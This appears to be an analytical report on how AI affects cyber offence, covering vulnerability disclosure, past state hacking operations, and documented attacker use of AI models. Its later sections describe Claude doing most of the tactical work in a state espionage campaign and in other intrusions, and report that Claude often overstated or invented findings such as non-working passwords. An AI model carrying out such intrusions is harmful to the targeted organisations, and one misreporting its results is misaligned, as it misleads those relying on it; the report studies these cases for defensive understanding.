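The later progress of Chinese models also doesn't show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos spurred China's hackers on. Kimi K3 could complete a simulated network attack by August, but its makers had strong commercial reasons to improve its coding whether or not Mythos existed. The idea that the announcement spurred the hackers on is reasonable but speculative, and the idea that it had no effect is also unproven, since a state would be unlikely to publicise a change in its hacking programme.

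### Scores and costs

A rival laboratory can use a published score to judge how far behind it is, and an attacker can use a published cost to decide whether something is worth trying. When AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest test network cost $168, anyone planning an attack could see that computing costs would be a minor obstacle. Defenders could conclude from the same number that any company that had counted on an attack being too much trouble to attempt needed a better defence.

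Outsiders do read such figures closely. Anthropic set the later price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The Chinese technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart, whose analysis ChinaTalk translated, took the new price band as a sign of how far the model had pulled ahead of Anthropic's other models. The commentator wrote that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is." The analysis concerned Anthropic's business, however, and is not evidence that any attacker has planned around a score.

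A capable adversary probably learns less from published scores than the attention paid to them suggests, because anyone with a strong model of their own can run the public tests on it. Scores are also imprecise, as ExploitBench showed. They are more useful to someone choosing between models that are for sale, such as a thief or a hospital's security team.

### Word that a product has a flaw

News that a particular product has an unspecified flaw used to be fairly harmless, because finding the flaw still took expert work. Defenders can use the news to set aside staff for the coming update, and companies that build the product into their own products know to expect a fix.

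In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, argued that even a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for an attacker to find it. He reported that his own AI agents could find a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the public patch was available (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). If he is right, an embargo fails as soon as the general subject of the flaw gets out, even if the details stay secret. He wants open-source projects to write and release patches faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

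The software developer Simon Willison found the post "somewhat alarming". In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) agreed with its conclusion that existing embargo practices look incompatible with discovery at this speed, and called for new ones. Schneier quoted both men and added one sentence restating the claim that a mere rumour is enough. Willison and Schneier are well informed and find the claim credible, but neither tested it.

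Willison also passed on figures from Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years, and then more than 40 in a single month. About three quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention. This is good evidence that many more people can now find real flaws, but it doesn't show that rumours helped them.

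Madhavapeddy also observed that suspicious traffic reached a website about ten minutes after developers had shared a fix for discussion. Those visitors could study the fix itself, which is much more than a rumour. Even "roughly what it was about" is more than Project Zero's early notices reveal. The claim therefore does not refute Project Zero's view that such notices are safe, but it suggests that one more careless detail could make them unsafe.

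Some maintainers doubt that flaws found with AI can be kept secret. On an open-source security mailing list in April 2026, Jeremy Stanley said he was tempted to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that they "should be considered already publicly known", because another person who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that he was increasingly treating them as public.

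Bachmeyer's rule takes too far the argument that attackers would have learned the same thing anyway. AISLE found six flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed, which suggests that different systems find different flaws, so some flaws are still worth keeping secret for a while. The rule seems safest for easy flaws in popular software, where many people are likely to be asking similar questions.

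### A patch and its advisory

A public patch reveals the flaw to anyone able to study it, but defenders also need the patch to fix the flaw, so there is little case for withholding it. A developer can, however, release the patch without explaining the flaw.

Linux developers have a custom of fixing a flaw in public, where anyone can read the change, and telling only a closed list of security engineers why it matters. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how this failed in the spring of 2026. Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for a recent Linux vulnerability were insufficient and shared a further patch the same day, following the custom and hoping that its significance would go unnoticed for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it meant and announced it, which ended the embargo.

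People could do this long before AI, but a project as large as Linux changes constantly, and few people had time to read every change for hidden meaning. Software that reads every change cheaply removes much of the protection that this volume gave. Embargoes are also weak because many people must keep the secret. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, blames the broken embargo on the same flaw, known as Dirty Frag, on the several parties involved, and argues that any flaw in the Linux kernel affects too many vendors for them ever to coordinate a release fully.

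### A full technical account, and the SharePoint case

A full account explains the flaw and may include proof-of-concept code showing that the flaw is real. This saves capable attackers some work and may give weaker ones something they could not have produced themselves. Security companies can also use the account to build protections, and other programmers can check their own code for the same mistake. If the account is published well after the patch, the risk is mostly to people who haven't updated. If it leaks before the patch, it is about as dangerous as anything short of a finished exploit.

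The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected security companies technical details of vulnerabilities before Microsoft releases patches, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Members occasionally receive proof-of-concept tools as well. In 2025 this arrangement came under suspicion over SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher, demonstrated the SharePoint flaw in May at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the earliest exploitation attempts to 7 July. Microsoft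 released a patch on 8 July, ProPublica reported, but it was incomplete, so the company had to issue further updates later that month.

Attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal (2025). Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers and a third China-based group that used the flaws to spread ransomware. The Chinese government denied involvement.

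Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, suspected that someone in MAPP had leaked the details. He noted in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that members are first notified two weeks before a patch and that the attacks began within that period. Microsoft had already expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign.

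Chinese members may also face conflicting obligations. A 2021 law requires companies and researchers who find a vulnerability to report it to a Chinese ministry within 48 hours. Experts cited in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) say some Chinese security companies also take part in hacking operations.

None of this established that there was a leak in 2025. Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories on the cause" and would not disclose the status of its investigation. The timing fits either a leak or a rediscovery, because anyone who followed the contest knew from May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a skilled team had weeks to look for it. The earlier cases make a leak more plausible, although Microsoft announced a confirmed breach only in the 2012 case.

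Microsoft changed the programme anyway. From July 2025, members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government no longer get proof-of-concept code. Instead, they get a more general written description when the patch comes out. Chinese members previously received information at least 24 hours before the patch. Claims Journal quotes Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, calling this a "fantastic change" because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives.

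The restriction removes both detail and advance notice, and the loss of advance notice may now matter more. If a rough description is enough to find a flaw, as Madhavapeddy claims, a vague warning sent two weeks early could do nearly as much damage as a precise one. But the restriction may also make customers of the affected companies wait longer for protection.

### A released tool or model

Someone with a ready-made tool can exploit a flaw without understanding it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of exploit code that even people with very little expertise can run, which widens the Goldilocks zone to include them. A released model adds more than any single tool because its users can look for flaws that nobody has published. Defenders can also run it on their own software without applying for access. The makers of an open-weight model can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

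OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was an early test of whether withholding a model works. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version and published it, to show that a malicious group could do the same and that OpenAI's caution was futile. They were right about GPT-2, but their point doesn't extend easily to Mythos Preview, because withholding a model gains more time when the model is harder to copy, and Mythos Preview was ahead of anything that well-funded competitors had released.

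In an article translated by ChinaTalk, the Chinese outlet Founder Park argued that if the best models stop being public, weaker laboratories can no longer distil them, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. It argued that these laboratories would find it hard even to learn how the best models solve problems. If that is right, Anthropic's announcement gave competitors much less than an ordinary product launch would have.

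That advantage depends on keeping adversaries from gaining access to the model. According to a Semafor report relayed by O'Brien in *China may have accessed Mythos*, the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and imposed export restrictions partly for that reason. The suspicion remains unproven, but if it is correct, the group could have used the model to look for vulnerabilities of its own choosing, which no reader of the April announcement could do.

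## What do past state operations show about existing capacity?

How much a state hacking group would gain from a model like Mythos Preview depends on what it can already do. States seldom describe their own operations, so outsiders rely on investigators, leaks and accusations by rival governments. That record is incomplete, but it shows that several states could sabotage an industrial plant, paralyse companies on other continents and spy on telephone networks before AI could have helped them much.

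### Stuxnet and the secret stockpile

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found Stuxnet, a program designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012, from interviews with officials involved, that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has acknowledged building it.

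Stuxnet exploited four zero-days. Most attacks at the time used none, so using four on one target suggests that its makers had a supply to draw on. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, point out that an intelligence service can't easily predict which vulnerabilities its operators will need, so it helps to have many on hand. They compare vulnerabilities to raspberries because both go bad fast. Vendors keep patching their products, so a stockpile that nobody replenishes soon loses its value.

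Besides zero-days, Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and Sanger reported that they tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. Few states could have done all that in 2010, and more vulnerabilities alone would not have enabled the others to do it.

### When a stockpile leaks

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. The most damaging one, which the group published in April 2017, was a Windows exploit called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft, so some vulnerabilities stay usable for years.

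In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw used by the EternalBlue exploit, a month before the exploit became public. Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

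NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. Its main target was Ukraine, but it also hit companies elsewhere, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. The leaked exploit can't account for all of that damage, because NotPetya had other ways of spreading. In February 2018, the US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military.

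Two states had thus used a third state's exploit in global attacks within three months of its publication. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and compared the leak to the theft of missiles from the US military. (The US government has a formal process for deciding which vulnerabilities to keep and which to report.) Delays in installing the patch deserve as much blame, since it had been available for two months before WannaCry and three before NotPetya.

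A state can also lose sole control of its hacking tools by using them, because a capable target may notice and copy them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought it most likely that the group had observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from what it saw.

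### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group began to enter the networks of infrastructure operators in mid-2021, both on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with major US military bases. Microsoft made the campaign public in May 2023 and judged, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

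In February 2024, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from US agencies and allies including ASD's ACSC, confirmed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and the US agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to cause disruption. They also found signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The group relied heavily on stolen credentials, so much of its activity looked like a legitimate user's.

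So far, the Volt Typhoon campaign is known to have gained access but not to have caused damage. How much of that access remains is disputed. In 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference that the group had failed to stay in critical infrastructure, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But in May 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the US cyber agency CISA had a new web page describing Chinese hackers as having successfully placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure.

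Private researchers have since added evidence for the gloomier view. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon had been working since late 2023 through a constantly changing set of hijacked devices. The group relied on them more after the FBI broke up an earlier network in early 2024. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*), though its lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that this was not "a complete census". The victims included Energy Department facilities and utilities, according to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

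These accounts may be compatible, because officials can remove intruders from the networks they know about while the same group enters others. Lumen sells security services and its findings are not official, but they agree with an April 2026 warning from CISA and partner agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that the agencies said several Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, were hiding behind hijacked home and office equipment. One network of such equipment had taken in more than 200,000 devices by 2024.

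Black Lotus Labs also confirmed zero-day campaigns against four products, so Volt Typhoon has secret vulnerabilities as well as stolen credentials. It seems to use whichever it needs for a given target.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon's aim is espionage. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries issued a joint advisory on Chinese state hacking that partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon. The hackers targeted telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks, according to NCSC-NZ's *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally* (2025). The stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, said the campaign had targeted more than 80 countries and over 600 companies, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks*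 (2025). The NSA and its partners linked the activity to three named Chinese companies that supply the army and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

The agencies had not observed the hackers using any zero-days. The hackers had "considerable success" with vulnerabilities that were already public, some years old, and with other avoidable weaknesses. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, had reported in February 2025 that the hackers got in with stolen credentials in all but one of the intrusions it investigated.

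Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the US government received a warning four years ago that the national telephone networks were in a "perilous" state. A congressional inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, which is suggestive but doesn't establish that the carrier helped.

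Salt Typhoon is the best evidence that a state can carry out espionage on a global scale using publicly known vulnerabilities. Investigators did not observe any zero-days, but they may have missed some, because known vulnerabilities are easier to recognise than new ones. The published record therefore probably overstates how much state operations rely on known vulnerabilities.

China also gets some of its capacity from contractors. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the domains of two hacking platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against US infrastructure. QTFY, the group that ran the platforms, works for a private company in Nanjing, according to an FBI affidavit described in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* reported that the group's targets included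 NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate.

### Counting zero-days

Individual cases don't show how often attackers use secret vulnerabilities. Google's threat intelligence group tries to count them. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, give these figures:

| Zero-days detected in use | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 100 | 78 | 90 |
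| Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Groups seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

For nearly a decade, Chinese groups have used more zero-days than any other state's groups. Business technology accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, or 48%, the highest share yet, up from 46% in 2024. About half of these were in security and networking products, which attackers like because they often can't run software that would detect an intruder.

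Google could link only 42 of the 90 to a particular kind of attacker. Commercial spyware companies were involved in 15 of these and state-linked groups in 12, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It was the first year in which spyware companies accounted for more than state-linked groups. Their customers are largely governments, so some of this is also state capacity. A government that can't find vulnerabilities itself has been able to buy their use for years.

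No full count of zero-days exists for 2026 yet. Google's figure of 141 exploited vulnerabilities covers only the first eight months and includes n-days. The quick exploitation behind that figure fits what Charrier and colleagues saw in 2025, when more Chinese espionage groups were exploiting vulnerabilities soon after disclosure and apparently sharing exploits.

All these counts understate what attackers have. Every zero-day in the 2025 count now has a patch, so the count leaves out any that attackers have kept secret. It also leaves out exploits that a state holds in reserve, since nobody can detect an attack that hasn't happened. Google's totals tend to rise as investigators discover old incidents. It first reported 75 zero-days for 2024 and now reports 78. Stuxnet is an extreme case of late discovery. Symantec found that an early version was in circulation by November 2007, more than two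 years before anyone recognised it.

Western operations are especially scarce in the public record, because American companies and allied governments compile most of it. The Shadow Brokers leak gave outsiders one of their few direct views of a leading state's stockpile, which held far more than the operations then attributed to the United States would have suggested. Official reports can also mislead by omission. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) calls China and Russia the most persistent and active cyber threats. But the assessment names neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon, as BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* points out.

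### China's rule on reporting vulnerabilities

A rule that China issued in July 2021 may add to its supply of vulnerabilities. Companies doing business in China must report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry, and they may not publish proof-of-concept code at all. Because researchers have to go to the vendor, which has to report to the ministry, the government will usually learn of a vulnerability before there is a patch.

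The rule took effect on 1 September 2021. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* (2021) quotes Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, warning that the rule could also reach foreign companies. A Western bounty platform that complied to keep receiving reports from Chinese researchers would have to pass on those reports within two days.

Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. Partners with access to the team's own database include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese army. A vulnerability can therefore pass legally from a company's engineers to people who attack foreign networks. It is harder to establish whether this happens often.

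In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of China's vulnerability-disclosure rule. Cary and Del Rosso are inclined to agree but caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Google's later figures don't settle the question. They show Chinese groups using fewer zero-days in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, and using more than any other state's groups before the rule existed, but the numbers are small and exclude undetected use.

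Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry were passing reports to vendors, patches and public notices should eventually have followed. One foreign company that complied with the rule also told them that it got no reports in return about its own products, while reports from China fell sharply. This could mean that the state is keeping vulnerabilities for its hackers. It could also result from rival offices failing to cooperate, which Cary and Del Rosso consider likely to some extent.

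The ministry's response to a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a great deal of other software, shows how seriously it takes early notice of vulnerabilities. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Log4j's developers in late 2021. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rule or on a contract, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022).

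The rule can also be read as defensive. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* notes that the rule emphasises preventing attacks on Chinese networks, and that its drafters almost certainly had foreign espionage in mind. Cary and Del Rosso accept that security companies with access to the reports could detect attacks before a patch is ready, which would be an advantage over the American system. The rule could serve both purposes, since the same report can help a government protect its own networks and attack someone else's.

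The evidence is stronger for a separate, older database that the Ministry of State Security runs itself. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious vulnerabilities while its hackers used them. By 2023, 151 private companies supported this database, and its membership rules require them to employ researchers and supply vulnerabilities. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the minimum requirements total at least 1,190 researchers and 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. These figures are quotas, not a count of what the ministry received, and are unrelated to the 2021 rule. They do show that China had a large, organised supply of vulnerabilities before AI could find them in bulk.

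### Do states already have enough?

It is roughly true that the strongest states already have so much capacity that published AI results add little. A government with over a thousand researchers already knows, without seeing a test score, that searching for vulnerabilities is worthwhile. China had the idea of automating the search independently of Anthropic. In 2017 it began a series of contests for automated discovery, exploitation and patching, and the head of the security company Qihoo 360 called the technology an "assassin's mace", meaning roughly a weapon that offsets a stronger opponent's advantages.

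The conclusion doesn't extend to the use of AI itself, because stockpiles have to be replenished. If vendors use AI to find and patch more of their own flaws, existing stockpiles will lose their value faster. A state that relied on human researchers would fall behind, even if it had plenty of vulnerabilities today.

Known flaws and stolen credentials also work best against organisations that neglect their security. Volt Typhoon's use of zero-days suggests that even a group skilled at getting in by other means finds some targets where those fail. Charrier and colleagues note that, historically, only the best-resourced groups had zero-days and that they guarded them closely, as people do with something scarce. If zero-days were plentiful, a state could use them on targets that wouldn't have been worth one before, and would lose less each time a victim discovered one.

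AI could also make stolen source code more useful. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to China, hackers took technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that such material could help the hackers find new vulnerabilities in the companies' products and then attack the companies' customers. Reading large amounts of code used to take scarce experts a long time, but models such as Mythos Preview do it well.

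### Does AI end the shortage of skilled people?

The opposite inference is that a shortage of skilled people limited states, and that AI removes this shortage. There clearly was a shortage, at least in the search for vulnerabilities. China set quotas, hired contractors and in 2017 stopped its researchers from taking the vulnerabilities they found to contests abroad. The quotas for the Ministry of State Security's database average about 1.6 vulnerabilities per researcher per year. These are minimums, and a flaw that an intelligence service wants may be much harder to find than an average one. Still, Project Zero's weekly finds and the journalist's WordPress flaw suggest that finding vulnerabilities takes far less skilled labour than it used to.

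But Salt Typhoon's hackers apparently didn't need to find any new vulnerabilities, so this shortage can't have held them back much. State operations also involve a lot of work besides finding vulnerabilities. Horka was struck by how much effort Volt Typhoon devoted "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace", as opposed to getting into its targets. Spies have to decide which of millions of people's calls matter, and saboteurs have to understand the equipment they want to break.

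AI can also do some of this work, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. But the models in those tests didn't have to hide from people who were looking for them, and Volt Typhoon puts much of its effort into hiding. US officials already suspect that hackers linked to China used an AI system in recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department (Bosch, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, 4 December 2026).

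AI will most likely ease the shortage unevenly. States will need fewer people to find flaws and write exploits, and will be increasingly limited by how well they can stay hidden, use what they steal and decide which risks are worth taking. These limits constrain a government less if it doesn't mind getting caught. NotPetya's makers, for instance, didn't need to stay hidden once the damage was done.

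### Why weaker states may gain more

AI would add to the large supply of vulnerabilities and people that China and the United States already have, but it would give a state with neither a new ability. Such states resemble the groups in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which can use the knowledge but can't produce it. In the WannaCry attack, for example, a state used an exploit that came from a leading state's stockpile and that it had no part in making.

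Spyware companies already sell to governments in this position, but they charge a lot, can turn a customer away and focus mainly on phones and web browsers. A government with its own AI system could search for vulnerabilities in whatever software its targets use, and no supplier could cut off its access if the model was open-weight.

Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean hackers in 2024 and none in 2025, yet US intelligence estimates that they probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Either the hackers used zero-days that Google missed, or the thefts didn't depend on them. If the thefts didn't depend on zero-days, a better supply of vulnerabilities might add less to North Korea's income than one would expect from the size of its hacking programme.

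A weaker state also needs access to a capable model. Developers restrict the strongest ones, and the open-weight Kimi K3 struggled even with AISI's simpler company network. A state using a model at that level would do best against organisations that had left old flaws unpatched, and Salt Typhoon's hackers have found such organisations without difficulty.

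## How have attackers been seen to use AI?

The first detailed public account of a state using AI to carry out most of an intrusion appeared in November 2025. Most of what outsiders have learned since then comes from companies that sell AI models or security services. Each company sees only part of an attack, such as the requests sent to its own model or the files on an exposed server, and has to infer the rest.

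### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

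Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets, decided which data to take and approved major steps such as starting to exploit a system. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in that needed two to ten minutes of a person's time.

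That estimate leaves out the work of building the software that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said people had done it. He thought the same campaign would have taken about ten people without AI.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

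Critics objected mainly to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. He also said the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, noted that a recent government advisory on Chinese state hacking had included detailed indicators. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up and which standard tools could have done.

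Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. That helped them, but everyone else had to accept the report without being able to check it.

The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and evidence he could not disclose. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send a message to the US government. Another possibility is that Claude was better than the Chinese models available to them.

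None of these critics showed that Anthropic's account was wrong, and later tests make it more believable. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 never finished an attack on AISI's simpler company network by itself. That result is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which a somewhat older model did most of the work but needed people to check and direct it.

### A zero-day from criminals

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by its threat intelligence group on 11 May, described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The exploit came from criminals who were planning to use it in a mass attack. Anthropic's report did not describe any zero-days.

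The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. Google did not name the tool. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so there are no known victims.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a language model to help find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. It based this conclusion on the exploit's code, which had the tidy, textbook style of a language model, with many explanatory comments and an invented severity score.

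The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for an exploit. Google points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, and that language models find such mistakes more easily than older automated tools do. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but doesn't prove it. Either way, the criminals still had to obtain passwords and organise the attack.

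Google also saw "significant interest" among Chinese and North Korean state hackers in using AI for vulnerability research. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thought this gave the group a collection of exploits that it could not practically have managed without AI. Suspected Chinese hackers also used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not link any of this activity to a new zero-day.

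### What most malicious users do

The cases that make the news are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks and did any later work themselves.

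Guru and colleagues gave each account in a sample of those Anthropic had banned a risk score based on the person behind it, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, so the sample may not represent everyone Anthropic banned, and it can't include anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

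A person's technical skill correlated weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. If the score is a fair measure, unskilled people could get nearly as much dangerous help from Claude as skilled people.

### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic called the cases the most notable and novel it had found and warned that they "aren't typical misuse".

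A Russian espionage operation used AI against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The hackers stole software for a military drone's vision system from its maker, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. AI helped at every stage, including writing deceptive emails, organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and revising malware that security products had caught. The hackers intervened mostly to adjust the system.

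A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group used Claude to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month, though some may not be real or usable flaws. It also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but only in its own lab. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not say that the Chinese state was behind it.

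The criminals in the report included people linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work".

A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least four websites with an exploit, developed with Claude, for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. It is unclear whether the activist or the model first noticed the flaw. Still, this case is in one way stronger than the one Google reported in May, because the exploit worked against real victims. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions,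 from another target.

All of the hacking in the report involved generally available Claude models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models, although the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Some criminals wanted a stronger model. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed. The report does not indicate whether the publicity around Mythos Preview prompted the attacks.

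The report is easier to check than its predecessor from November 2025. It includes indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. An X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic was publishing more claims that "cannot be verified". Outsiders still cannot verify the most important claims, since only Anthropic can see what the attackers asked Claude to do and how much it did.

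### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denied it.

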